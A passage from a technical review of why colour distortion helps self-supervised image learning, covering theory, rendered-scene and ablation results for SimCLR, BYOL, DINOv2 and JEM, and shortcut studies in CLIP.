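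$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H(g(x))$$

The first term measures how much the outputs for the two views disagree. H is the entropy of the outputs, which is largest when they spread evenly over the available range. With an unlimited number of negatives, SimCLR's alignment and spreading terms play the same roles. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The rendering function is smooth and invertible, so every view reveals all the factors that produced it.
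- Every combination of factor values can occur, although the factors may depend on one another.
- Each style factor has some chance of changing between views, but it need not change every time.
- The output has as many dimensions as there are content factors, and training reaches the lowest possible loss.

An encoder that outputs only the content c, rescaled to spread evenly, minimises both terms at once. Any other encoder with the lowest loss must therefore also give both views in every pair the same output. Its output can't depend on style, because the two views in some pairs would then get different outputs. It can't drop part of the content either, because its outputs could then no longer fill all the dimensions evenly. Its output is therefore an invertible function of c.

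This seems to contradict the theorem by Robinson and colleagues, in which an encoder with the lowest loss can ignore any given feature. The results differ because a single feature can fill the whole output in their model, whereas here the output has exactly enough room for all the content. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, an encoder with a narrower output learned only a mixture of the content factors, while one with a wider output also encoded style in the spare room.

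In another simulation, each input had five content factors and five style factors. R² was the share of the variation in a factor that could be predicted from the output. When every style factor changed in every pair, R² was 1.00 for content and 0.07 for style. When each style factor had only a 75% chance of changing, the figures were 1.00 and 0.06. When style depended on content, R² for style rose to 0.80, partly because some of the style could then be predicted from the content.

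The theorem explains why colour distortion removes colour from SimCLR's output, since the distortion turns colour into style. But the theorem doesn't explain why features are poor without it. Under cropping alone, the object's class would also be content, so the encoder should recover both class and colour.

### Which factors survive in rendered scenes

Von Kügelgen and colleagues created Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered images, to find out which factors the usual augmentations preserve. Each image shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a dragon, lit by a coloured spotlight against a coloured background. Because the researchers know every factor behind each image, they can test which ones a trained network's output contains.

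They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR's loss and an eight-number output, then tried to predict each factor from that output. The table gives accuracy for the class, where guessing would score 0.14, and R² for the other factors. Small crops use SimCLR's range of 8% to 100% of the image, and large crops cover at least 80%.

| Augmentations | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
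|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

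With SimCLR's own crops and no colour distortion, the output encodes the background hue perfectly and nothing else, so class accuracy is no better than guessing. With large crops, the output also encodes the object's hue, but class accuracy is still only 0.28. Small crops probably lose the object's hue because many of them miss most of the object, while nearly all include some background. Adding colour distortion to small crops reduced R² for the background hue to 0.02 and raised class accuracy to 1.00.

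This is direct evidence of the colour shortcut, because the researchers read the colours from a trained network, whereas Chen and colleagues computed their histograms from pixels. However, the shortcut is unusually easy in the rendered scenes, because a single number sets the hue of each background and cropping does not change it. Two crops of a photograph, by contrast, have only similar colours.

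Training with colour distortion alone gives a class accuracy of 0.42 and keeps much of the information about the object's position. This fits the idea that the network matches views by their layout.

The last row of the table doesn't fully support von Kügelgen and colleagues' conclusion that the two augmentations together isolate class as the only content. They made the object's position, hue and rotation depend on other factors, so some of the scores for those properties could come from class information. But they chose the spotlight's position independently of the class, and the output still predicts it with an R² of 0.93. Shading on the object may reveal where the light is, even after cropping and colour distortion.

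They also produced pairs by rendering the scene twice with some factors changed, which fits their assumptions better than editing pixels does. When they changed the positions of the object and the spotlight but kept the colours the same, the output encoded both the background hue (0.97) and the class (1.00). An easy colour cue therefore doesn't always suppress information about the object. Unlike re-rendering, cropping cuts away parts of the object, which makes the class harder to match between views while the background hue stays just as easy to match.

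The theorem's weakest assumption is that every view reveals all the factors behind it. A crop that shows only background doesn't reveal the class. The division into content and style is also too strict for photographs, because a factor counts as content only if it is exactly the same in both views. Each crop changes a photograph's colour histogram a little, so the histogram would count as style, and the theorem would wrongly predict that cropping alone removes it.

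The researchers acknowledge that the network seems to encode shortcuts when they use only one augmentation. They suggest that editing pixels adds variation the renderer could never produce, and that the network may encode some of this variation instead of class. The theorem also assumes the lowest possible loss, but real training uses a limited number of negatives.

They ran three further checks:

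- In the layer before the output, which has 100 numbers, small crops alone gave a class accuracy of 0.20 and an R² of 1.00 for background hue. The last layer is therefore not where the class information disappears.
- Barlow Twins, a method that uses no negatives and instead trains the output dimensions to be uncorrelated with each other, gave almost the same result with small crops alone (0.15 for class and 1.00 for background hue).
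- On MPI3D-real, a set of small photographs of objects moved by a robot arm, small crops alone again gave 1.00 for background colour. R² for the object's shape was close to zero both with and without colour distortion. But a supervised network reached only 0.25 for shape on the unaltered photographs, so this data set is a poor test of whether colour distortion restores shape.

### Feature decoupling

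*Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* describes how training proceeds as well as which encoder has the lowest loss. Its model of an image is

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns of M are a fixed set of patterns, and z determines which of them appear in a given image. Only a few do, so the paper calls them sparse features. The noise ξ, which the paper calls dense, affects every pixel of every image and is much larger in total than the patterns. Labels depend only on the patterns, so a useful network should learn them and ignore the noise.

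Without augmentation, the two views are identical and the network learns the noise. Noise is better for telling images apart because it is unique to each image, whereas many images share each pattern. The paper proves that, in this case, the network's output for an image points in almost the same direction as its output for that image's noise alone. The loss still falls close to zero, but a linear classifier trained on these features fails however many labels it has.

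The paper models cropping as a random mask that gives about half the pixels to one view and the rest to the other. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so the noise in one view doesn't help identify the other. Each pattern spreads over many pixels and therefore appears in both views. The paper calls this feature decoupling, because the mask breaks the link between the two views' noise but not between their patterns. It proves that a network with one hidden layer then learns the patterns and almost none of the noise. A linear classifier on the network's features makes few errors with a moderate number of labels.

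The experiments used CIFAR-10 images. Visualisations of what individual units respond to showed meaningless features in a network trained without augmentation. With cropping alone, the network learned some meaningful features but kept a dense mixture of colour features. Adding colour distortion removed some of this mixture and made the features for edges and shapes much clearer. In an AlexNet, each unit also responded to fewer images when colour distortion was added. These results help fill the gap in Chen and colleagues' evidence, but they come only from small images and rely mainly on visual inspection.

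The theorem's weakest assumption is that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, because colour isn't. Suppose four pixels have noise values of 0.3, −0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. A view that keeps only the first and third gives no information about the noise in the other two. But if a reddish tint adds 0.4 to all four pixels, it appears in both views despite the masking. Because it assumes independent noise, the theorem implies that something like cropping is enough, but in the experiments it wasn't. The mathematics doesn't include colour distortion, so the claim that it decouples colour rests on the experiments.

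### A bound based on distances between augmented images

The two theorems above don't include colour distortion as an operation on pixels. Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, try to include both cropping and colour distortion. They derive an upper limit on the loss of a simple classifier, which compares an image's output with the average output of each class:

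$$R_{\text{sup}} \le \frac{1}{1-\kappa}\Big[R_{\text{con}} - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\log(\mathrm{Col}+1) + D_{\text{class}} + D_{\text{image}}\Big]$$

R_sup is the classifier's loss and R_con is the contrastive loss. Col is the number of negatives that share the image's class, and κ is the probability that there is at least one. The augmentations enter through the two distances:

- D_class compares different images of the same class. It takes a random augmented copy of one image and measures the distance to the nearest possible augmented copy of the other.
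- D_image is the largest distance between any two augmented copies of the same image.

Stronger augmentation should lower D_class, because it can more easily turn one image of a class into something like another. It also raises D_image, because copies of the same image can differ more. The best augmentations balance the two. This form of the limit assumes that the encoder's output for an original image equals the average of its outputs for the augmented copies. Without that assumption, D_image is multiplied by five.

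The colour shortcut could show up in D_class. An encoder that responded only to colour could match crops well, but its D_class would be large because it would give a red bus and a white bus distant outputs.

Cui and colleagues then estimate the distances from pixels, assuming that similar images give similar outputs. They model each image as a set of meaningful areas, such as the wheels and windscreen of a car, and the pixels in each area vary around an average for that kind of area. Let σ measure this variation over a whole crop. If one crop shows only a wheel, a small enough crop of another car will also show only a wheel, and the distance between them is at most about 2σ. They model colour distortion as multiplying each colour channel by a random factor, and argue that a suitable factor brings the second crop exactly to the average, which halves the limit to σ.

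A larger crop usually contains several areas, so the limit has an extra term for the difference between them, which changing the colours can't remove. They use this term to explain why colour distortion without cropping scored only 18.8% in SimCLR's ablation, compared with 56.3% for the two together. The formula doesn't predict either figure, and their argument doesn't cover the score for cropping alone.

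The halving step doesn't work as they describe it, because it uses a different factor for each pixel, while their definition allows only one factor per channel for the whole view. If two pixels of a channel have values of 0.4 and 0.6 and the average is 0.5, the first needs a factor of 1.25 and the second about 0.83, so no single factor works for both.

A deeper problem is that, in the model, the same kind of area has the same average colour in every image. The bodywork of a red car and a white car would have the same average colour, so the model leaves out one of the main things colour distortion could do, which is to make the colours of such images overlap.

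The limit is also very loose in SimCLR's default setting. With 4,095 other images in the batch and 1,000 equally common classes, the chance that none of them shares an image's class is about 1.7%, so the factor 1/(1 − κ) is about 60. Cui and colleagues point out that one could replace the terms for shared classes with those from other published bounds.

Their experiments support the idea of a balance more than they support the derivation. They trained ResNet-18s on two sets of small images, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and varied the range of crop sizes and the probability of colour jitter. The settings with the smallest sum of the two distances also gave the highest linear evaluation scores. But each experiment varied one operation while the other stayed at its default. The default includes converting 20% of views to greyscale, so the experiments don't test cropping without any change of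 colour.

### Feature dropout

The content and style theorem treats augmentations as a way of teaching the network what to ignore, which is also the usual explanation. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Dropout*, argue that this invariance can't be the whole purpose, for three reasons:

- Many tasks need the properties that augmentations change. Colour helps to identify birds, for example, and brightness helps to tell the time of day.
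- Repeated changes of brightness can turn any picture completely black or white. An encoder that was truly invariant to them would have to give every picture the same output.
- If researchers wanted invariance to hue, they could convert every image to greyscale. They usually don't, because colour is useful.

The second argument applies only to perfect invariance, which SimCLR's loss doesn't require. It does count against the content and style theorem, in which the outputs for the two views agree exactly. The third argument fits the finding in *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* that removing colour altogether made the features worse.

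Tamkin and colleagues propose that augmentations work as feature dropout. An augmentation that destroys an easy feature in some pairs stops that feature from suppressing the others, but the network can still learn it from the pairs in which it survives. If they are right, colour distortion should make a network learn shape as well as colour.

To test the idea, Tamkin and colleagues used a viewmaker, a second network that learns to produce augmentations. It makes limited changes to each image and, like the lens of Minderer and colleagues, learns to raise the loss that the encoder is trained to lower. They placed a shape, digit or letter on CIFAR-10 pictures, so that each image contained both an object and a symbol to recognise.

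The viewmaker learned to interfere with the symbols, for example by drawing extra marks on letters. The researchers augmented single images 1,200 times and checked how well another network could still identify the symbol. The symbol was either clearly recognisable or effectively destroyed. SimCLR's standard augmentations did not produce this split.

In another version of the experiment, the viewmaker could not change the area around the symbol. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy in per cent for networks trained with SimCLR's loss.

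| Overlaid symbol | What the classifier identifies | Standard augmentations | Viewmaker | Viewmaker that can't alter the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Object in photograph | 76.0 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| Shape | Symbol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Digit | Object in photograph | 58.8 | 69.3 | 50.7 |
| Digit | Symbol | 86.7 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| Letter | Object in photograph | 74.8 | 71.9 | 23.2 |
| Letter | Symbol | 94.1 | 96.9 | 71.8 |

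The network learned to identify both the photographs and the symbols fairly well when the viewmaker could destroy the symbols. Without that ability, accuracy on the photographs fell by 19 to 54 points, and the network also became worse at identifying letters. The researchers suggest that it may have learned a letter's colour at the expense of its identity. On photographs without symbols, the viewmaker scored 84.5% and the standard augmentations 86.2%, so the viewmaker is not simply a better source of augmentations.

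The protected area is identical in both views and may include some of the photograph around the symbol, so the network could match those pixels without recognising the symbol. Either way, the result shows that a signal that augmentation never removes can suppress learning about the rest of the image.

Tamkin and colleagues also prove a theorem for a linear encoder. Each input has several features, and a correlation between 0 and 1 sets how closely the two views agree on each one. Adding noise to a feature lowers its correlation. If the network has already partly learned that feature and the network's weights are small, the next small training step improves every other feature not yet learned well more than it would have without the noise. The noise lowers the probability the network assigns to the right partner, which strengthens the gradient that fades as the loss saturates.

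In a longer simulated run, 50 features agreed perfectly between views and one weak feature had a correlation of at most 0.5. Adding noise to the 50 strong features after step 50 of 150 sped up the learning of the weak one, with little harm to the others. Adding noise to fewer features had a smaller effect.

The account's weakest assumption is that colour in photographs behaves like these symbols and simulated features. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their images are synthetic and that real networks are far from linear. They did not test cropping with and without colour distortion on ordinary photographs.

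### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The explanations differ most clearly on how often colour has to change. Suppose researchers train SimCLR on photographs with random cropping, and in a share q of the pairs they also recolour one view so thoroughly that its colours give no information about the original. They leave the colours in the other pairs unchanged. The table shows what three of the explanations seem to predict, although the papers don't state these predictions.

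| Explanation | Recognition of objects as q rises from 0 to 1 | Colour information in the output at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Content and style | Good throughout | None, unless the output has spare room |
| Feature decoupling | Improves steadily and is best at q = 1 | Less than at q = 0 |
| Feature dropout | Poor at q = 0, then much better while colour still survives in some pairs | Still present |

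The bound of Cui and colleagues doesn't predict which features the network learns. For a given encoder, D_image is the same whether recolouring happens in 1% of pairs or 99%, because it depends only on the most different copies that the augmentations could produce. In their experiments, the distance between copies of the same image grew with the probability of jitter, but they measured it on a sample of augmented copies.

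Existing results support different explanations. SimCLR's poor score with cropping alone and the chance-level class accuracy for small crops in Causal3DIdent count against the content and style theorem at q = 0. But in von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulation, the encoder discarded style factors that stayed the same in a quarter of the pairs, as their theorem predicts but feature dropout does not. In Tamkin and colleagues' experiments, the network kept symbols the viewmaker had often destroyed, which fits feature dropout.

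These two results may be compatible, because they come from different layers of the network. The simulation measured the final output, z, on which the loss acts, whereas Tamkin and colleagues trained their classifiers on an earlier layer, h. Experiments on Causal3DIdent measured both, and after training with small crops and colour distortion, R² for background hue was 0.02 in z but 0.58 in h. The proposed experiment should therefore measure colour in both layers, since the network could discard it from z, as the content and style theorem predicts, but keep it in h, as feature dropout predicts.

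## Removing colour distortion from other methods and at larger scale

Most of the evidence about colour distortion so far comes from SimCLR and the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. Researchers have since removed the distortion from methods that use no negatives, and from larger networks trained on up to 142 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell each time, by anywhere from about one point to more than 20.

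### BYOL, a method without negatives

*Bootstrap your own latent* proposes BYOL, a method from DeepMind that trains a network to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. The network that learns, called the online network, has an encoder and a projection head like SimCLR's, followed by one more small network, the predictor. The copy, called the target network, has only an encoder and a projection head. At each training step, the program makes two views of an image, much as SimCLR does. The target network processes one view, and the online network processes the other and tries to predict the target's output. With q as the prediction and z′ as the target's output, the loss is

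$$\mathcal{L} = 2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(q, z')$$

This is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 4 when they are opposite. Gradient updates change only the online network's weights. After each step, the target network's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the online network's, initially 1% in the ablations below. The loss never compares different images, so BYOL has no negatives.

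BYOL uses no negatives, so a constant output would bring its loss to zero. In practice it does not learn a constant output, although the researchers have only hypotheses about why. It needs both its predictor and its target network. ImageNet accuracy was 0.2% without the predictor and 0.3% without the target network, both close to the 0.1% of random guessing.

The researchers trained BYOL and their own version of SimCLR for 300 epochs with different augmentations and averaged three runs per setting. They altered both views of each pair, whereas the ablation in the SimCLR paper altered only one. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy in per cent, with the change from the full set of augmentations in brackets. The full set is cropping, flipping, colour jitter, greyscale, blur and solarisation.

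| Augmentations | BYOL | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 72.5 | 67.9 |
| Without flip | 71.9 (−0.6) | 67.3 (−0.6) |
| Without blur | 71.2 (−1.3) | 65.2 (−2.7) |
| Without colour jitter | 71.8 (−0.7) | 63.7 (−4.2) |
| Without greyscale | 70.3 (−2.2) | 61.9 (−6.0) |
| Without jitter and greyscale | 63.4 (−9.1) | 45.7 (−22.2) |
| Crop, jitter and greyscale only | 70.7 (−1.8) | 64.2 (−3.7) |
| Crop only | 59.4 (−13.1) | 40.3 (−27.6) |

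Removing colour distortion lowers BYOL's accuracy less than half as much as it lowers SimCLR's. With cropping alone, BYOL keeps about four fifths of its accuracy and SimCLR about three fifths. Colour distortion is still by far the most important addition to cropping for both methods. Adding it raises BYOL's accuracy by 11.3 points, while adding blur instead raises it by only 1.7.

### Jitter and greyscale as partial substitutes

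SimCLR's original ablation did not test jitter and greyscale separately. In the SimCLR column above, accuracy falls by 4.2 points without jitter and by 6.0 without greyscale. If the two had separate effects, removing both would lower accuracy by about 10 points, but it falls by 22.2.

SimCLR scores 45.7% without greyscale or colour jitter. Greyscale alone raises this to 63.7%, a gain of 18.0 points, and jitter alone raises it to 61.9%, a gain of 16.2. Using both gains only 22.2 points, so either one alone provides most of the combined gain.

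The colour-histogram conjecture explains this well, because the two operations have little in common except that they make colour unreliable. Jitter alters at least one view in 96% of pairs but usually leaves some colour information, whereas greyscale leaves about two thirds of pairs untouched and makes hue useless in the rest. Either alone seems to be enough to stop a network from relying on colour, and adding the other brings only a modest gain.

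Jitter changes both colour and brightness, while greyscale changes only colour. Greyscale without jitter recovers four fifths of the gain, so hue and saturation probably matter more to the shortcut than brightness does. Bordes and colleagues' experiment with cropping and greyscale suggested the same, but here every row uses the same training setup.

### Why BYOL might depend less on colour distortion

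"Bootstrap Your Own Latent" accepts the colour-histogram conjecture for contrastive methods but argues that BYOL's objective rewards learning more than colour. BYOL's online network is trained to predict the target network's output. If that output reflects shape as well as colour, keeping information about shape lowers the loss, even when the two views have identical colour histograms.

Suppose, ignoring the division by length, that the target's output consists of two independent numbers. One is +1 for warm-coloured images and −1 for cool ones, and the other is +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. An online network that detects only colour predicts the first number exactly, but its best guess for the second is 0, so its squared error is always 1. If it also detects animals, the error falls to 0. With a contrastive loss, detecting animals would not reduce the loss in this way once colour had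 separated the images.

However, the target network is a delayed copy of the online network, so its output reflects shape only if the online network recently encoded shape. If the target moves 1% of the way towards the online network at each step, half of any change in the online network reaches it within 69 steps, about a fifth of an epoch. If the online network stopped encoding shape, the target would soon stop too, and colour alone could then be enough to bring the loss to zero. The incentive therefore helps to preserve features but does not rule out a network that encodes only colour.

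The researchers argue that BYOL tends to move away from such solutions. With the best possible predictor, the loss equals the part of the target's output that cannot be predicted from the online network's output, so the online network cannot lower the loss by discarding information. As evidence that features build up gradually, they trained a network to predict the outputs of a fixed, untrained network. The untrained network scored 1.4% on ImageNet, and the trained one scored 18.8%. BYOL repeats this step continually, using a target that improves.

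*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* reports that, in preliminary tests, planted random bits suppressed other features in BYOL too. This suggests that the explanation above is incomplete, because a planted signal should then do BYOL little harm, as the rest of the target's output would still be worth predicting. Chen, Luo and Li mention the result in one sentence without figures, so it is unclear whether BYOL needed more bits than SimCLR to fail. They expected the same of SwAV, a method that groups images into clusters, because the bits would allow perfect clusters.

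Barlow Twins, which also has no negatives, provides firmer evidence. It did no better than SimCLR on von Kügelgen and colleagues' rendered scenes when cropping was the only augmentation. In both cases the easy signal was identical in the two views, whereas the colours of two crops of a photograph differ. Removing negatives may therefore protect a network from a shortcut only when the signal differs between the views.

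The BYOL ablation also can't confirm its designers' suspicion that the lack of negatives makes the difference. BYOL adds a predictor and a target network as well, and either could affect how much the model relies on colour.

### Four augmentation settings for DINOv2

BYOL and SimCLR both used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Moutakanni and colleagues used Meta's DINOv2 method to test whether colour distortion still matters with far more data and larger networks. Like BYOL, DINOv2 has a student network that learns and a teacher network that is a running average of the student. Each network assigns every view probabilities over many learned categories, and the student has to match the teacher's probabilities for a different view of the same image.

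The original version of this method, DINO, prevents collapse by adjusting the teacher's output in two ways. Centring subtracts the average output, and sharpening concentrates each output on a few categories (Scardecchia, 2025, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*). DINOv2 adds masked-patch prediction, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for patches of a large crop that are hidden from the student.

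For each image, DINOv2 makes two large crops, each covering 32% to 100% of the image, and eight small ones, each covering 5% to 32%. The student processes all ten crops, while the teacher processes only the large ones. Moutakanni and colleagues compared four ways of producing these views.

| Setting | Crops | Other changes (jitter, greyscale, blur, flip, solarisation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Random size and position | Chosen separately for each view |
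| Shared | Random size and position | Chosen once per image and applied to all its views |
| Crop + Resize | Random size and position | None |
| Crop | Random position at a fixed zoom | None |

Colour distortion could help in two ways. It adds variety, because a photograph has different colours each time it comes up in training, which in effect enlarges the data set. It also enforces invariance, because when two views have different colours, the loss penalises outputs that depend on colour. The Shared setting separates these effects. Under Shared, a photograph of a beach may look green in one epoch and purple in the next, but all its views in any one step have the same tint, so the network gets the variety without being penalised for using colour. Comparing Original with Shared therefore measures the benefit of enforcing invariance, and comparing Shared with Crop + Resize measures the benefit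 of variety.

Shared is also a strict test for a colour shortcut. The two crops of the beach have histograms as similar as they would without distortion, and a tint that differs between images would make matching by colour even easier. A network prone to the shortcut should therefore do about as badly under Shared as with cropping alone.

### Results at three data sizes

Moutakanni and colleagues trained a ViT-L, a Vision Transformer with about 300 million parameters, on three collections of images. When trained on ImageNet-1k, the 1.28 million photographs that SimCLR used, Shared scored 1.3 points below Original under linear evaluation. The gap was 1.0 points with ImageNet-22k, which has about 14 million images, and 0.4 points with LVD-142M, which has 142 million. The networks on the two larger sets also trained for five times as many steps, with different settings, so the amount of data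 is not the only possible reason the gap shrank.

Even in the plainest setting, with Crop and masked patches but no colour changes, a ViT-L trained on ImageNet-22k scored 84.0% on ImageNet. I-JEPA, which also learns by predicting hidden parts of images, scored 71.3% with a larger network trained on the same data and 79.3% with another network trained on ImageNet-1k.

On ImageNet-1k, Original and Shared both scored above 80%, while Crop + Resize scored 78.7%. Longer training on this small data set made the networks without colour changes worse, which Moutakanni and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They conclude that augmentation helps mainly by artificially enlarging the data set, and that enforcing invariance is secondary.

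Their results on LVD-142M are less clear on this point. They trained DINOv2 on that dataset with and without masked-patch prediction, in case this prediction task was making up for the missing augmentations. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. The last column is from a separate test of invariance, which measured the average cosine similarity between a network's outputs for 16 altered copies of the same image.

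| Setting | With masked-patch prediction | Without it | Similarity of altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 84.0 | 0.69 |
| Shared | 84.0 | 82.6 | 0.64 |
| Crop + Resize | 83.5 | 82.6 | 0.58 |
| Crop | 83.4 | 82.1 | 0.56 |

Without masked-patch prediction, Shared does no better than Crop + Resize, so the added variety doesn't help. Original gains 1.4 points from applying different changes to each view. So in the version of DINOv2 closest to a pure agreement objective, all the benefit of colour changes and the other alterations seems to come from invariance, even with 142 million images. That benefit is small, though, and it is the combined effect of colour changes, blur, flips and solarisation.

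The last column shows that Shared does not separate the two effects perfectly. Its features respond less to alterations than those of Crop + Resize, although the loss does not require invariance in either setting. Training on many tints probably makes a network somewhat less sensitive to them anyway.

Cropping without colour changes also helped on some tasks outside ImageNet. After training on ImageNet-22k, the Crop network reached 85.1% accuracy on traffic signs, compared with 80.3% for Original, but 76.9% on logos, compared with 80.1%. Colour distinguishes many signs and many logos, so loss of colour information can't explain both results. Crop + Resize did worse than Original on signs, at 76.3%, which suggests that the fixed zoom caused Crop's improvement there.

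### From DINOv2 back to contrastive losses

Moutakanni and colleagues disprove the general claim that methods rewarding agreement between views need colour distortion to learn good features. They tested only DINOv2 and acknowledge that other methods might give different results, so their work does not show that SimCLR would have learned good features from crops alone with more training images.

DINOv2 with crops alone scores 82.1% even without masked-patch prediction, which SimCLR also lacks (see the table above). The two methods differ in other ways too. DINOv2's loss matches probabilities over categories instead of picking the other crop of the same image out of a batch, its networks are Vision Transformers more than ten times the size of a ResNet-50, and it takes ten crops from each image instead of two. Any of these differences could weaken the colour shortcut.

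Variety alone is also unlikely to explain SimCLR's results on ImageNet. Colour distortion gave the supervised networks that Chen and colleagues trained the same variety, but it changed their accuracy by at most about one percentage point, whereas it raises SimCLR's by more than 20. Contrastive training may need more data than supervised training, but a difference that large would be surprising.

The Shared setting would directly test why colour distortion helps SimCLR. If colour distortion helps by adding variety, SimCLR should score almost as well when both views have the same random tint as when they have different ones. If it helps by making the two views' histograms differ, the score should stay near the 45.7% that SimCLR reaches without colour distortion, or fall below it.

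Training settings could also account for part of SimCLR's loss of accuracy. Moutakanni and colleagues trained DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k with Crop + Resize, and it scored 49.6% with hyperparameters tuned for the larger collections and 78.7% with hyperparameters tuned for ImageNet-1k. Changing only the learning rate raised the score from 49.6% to 74.2%. The BYOL ablation kept its hyperparameters fixed as it removed augmentations, so better tuning might narrow the gap between cropping alone and the full set of augmentations.

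Moutakanni and colleagues found that Original's advantage over cropping without colour changes grew with network size, from 0.6 points for the two smallest networks to 1.5 for the largest. They take this as further evidence that augmentation prevents overfitting, since larger networks need more data.

### A 2026 ablation that found a larger effect

*Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues, 2026) introduced JEM, a student-teacher method that compares patches instead of whole views. Two of its researchers, Oquab and Bojanowski, had also worked on the DINOv2 augmentation study, and Bojanowski had filtered colour out of his training images in 2017.

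JEM places the student's and teacher's crops on a common grid, so each patch in the overlap covers the same part of the photograph in both views. The student has to match the teacher's output for every patch in the overlap, including patches hidden from the student. Two further terms in the loss prevent collapse.

Seitzer and colleagues trained a ViT-L on ImageNet-22k for 250,000 steps, removing one part of the method at a time. Removing the small crops, the masking or the shift between the two views lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 1.6 points from 82.8%. Removing the independent colour and other photometric changes lowered it to 74.8%. On ADE20k, a test of labelling every pixel in a scene, the score for overlap with the correct regions fell from 48.1 to 31.4.

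On the same data, DINOv2 lost only 1.0 points when its views shared the same changes. The training and scoring differed, so the two losses are not strictly comparable, but JEM's design suggests why its loss is so much larger. Its two views use the same grid and zoom, so a visible patch of brick wall has identical pixels in both unless colour distortion or blur alters them. The network can match such patches by their exact colours without recognising a wall, whereas two ordinary crops have only similar colour histograms. Seitzer and colleagues believe the photometric changes make the network ignore pixel-level details that would otherwise offer "a shortcut solution", but they did not test which details the network used.

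The difference between JEM and DINOv2 is therefore much like the difference between random bits and colour histograms. An easy signal seems to do more damage the more exactly two views agree on it. Neither method uses negatives, so the size of the effect depends on more than whether the loss is contrastive.

### Current practice

The strongest image networks trained without labels still use colour jitter. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (*DINOv3*, 2025) trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion images, with DINOv2's losses plus a term for the quality of patch features. In Seitzer and colleagues' comparison, DINOv3 has the highest ImageNet accuracy, 89.0%, while JEM reaches 86.9% at a similar size with less data. *Growing to See* (2026), which trains smaller networks with DINOv3's public recipe, lists its standard augmentations as colour jitter, greyscale, blur and solarisation.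 JEM uses the photometric changes from BYOL.

This recipe comes from SimCLR. BYOL adopted SimCLR's augmentations and added solarisation, and Scardecchia notes that DINO followed BYOL. Meta's researchers kept the recipe even after their colleagues showed that DINOv2 could work without it. One likely reason is that colour changes add almost no computation and still raise ImageNet accuracy by about a point.

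Moutakanni and colleagues note that masked autoencoders and I-JEPA, which learn by filling in missing parts of an image, use random resized cropping and no colour changes. They don't reward agreement between two differently coloured views, so colour can't serve as the same kind of shortcut.

Researchers who work with specialised images choose augmentations to suit their data. *Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging* (2026) reports that DINOv2's usual augmentations gave 66.70% accuracy on a set of scientific images, no better than supervised training from scratch. Adding random changes of brightness and contrast raised accuracy to 77.32%, while adding vertical flips lowered it to 31.32%. The gain from brightness and contrast changes resembles SimCLR's gain from colour distortion, but it could come from added variety as easily as from preventing the model from using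 a shortcut.

*Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) used BYOL on images of radio galaxies and found that cropping and colour jitter mattered most. When the researchers also made views with a variational autoencoder, removing the jitter slightly improved linear evaluation results. They suggest that jitter was less necessary because the autoencoder's images already varied in brightness. One source of variation seems to have replaced another, as with jitter and greyscale in SimCLR.

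Multispectral photographs, which record bands of light beyond red, green and blue, are an exception to the general practice of using colour distortion. *Self-supervised training for high-resolution close-range multispectral remote sensing imagery* (2026) trains a network with MoCo-v3, a contrastive method, without colour jitter, greyscale or solarisation, and describes omitting jitter as common practice in this field. Greyscale conversion would erase the relative strength of the bands, which is probably the main reason for using a multispectral camera.

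## The same weakness in agreement objectives for captions, sound, video and language

SimCLR makes both views by altering one photograph. Other agreement objectives use views that already come in pairs, such as a photograph and its caption, a recording and its description, or two frames of a video. Researchers have found the same weakness in all three, but colour distortion is not a general remedy because the pairs share different signals. They have also found it in a method meant to find truth inside language models, where the two views are a statement and its opposite.

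### Numbers planted in photographs and captions

CLIP trains a picture encoder and a text encoder with a contrastive loss that treats a picture and its caption as a positive pair. The two views share only what the caption mentions, so a colour histogram is of little use for matching them.

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, gave the two views, image and caption, an easier signal to share. They assigned each photograph a number, overlaid it on the picture as handwritten digits and appended it to each of the picture's five captions. They did this after augmentation so that augmentation would not remove the digits. They then fine-tuned CLIP and trained VSE++, a smaller model, from scratch on two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and MS-COCO.

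Each model had to find the right caption for a picture and the right picture for a caption. The score adds up six percentages, for how often the right item ranked in the top one, five and ten in each direction, so the maximum is 600. Both models scored perfectly when the test pairs included numbers. The table gives their scores on pairs without numbers.

| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and latent target decoding | With numbers and implicit feature modification |
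|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
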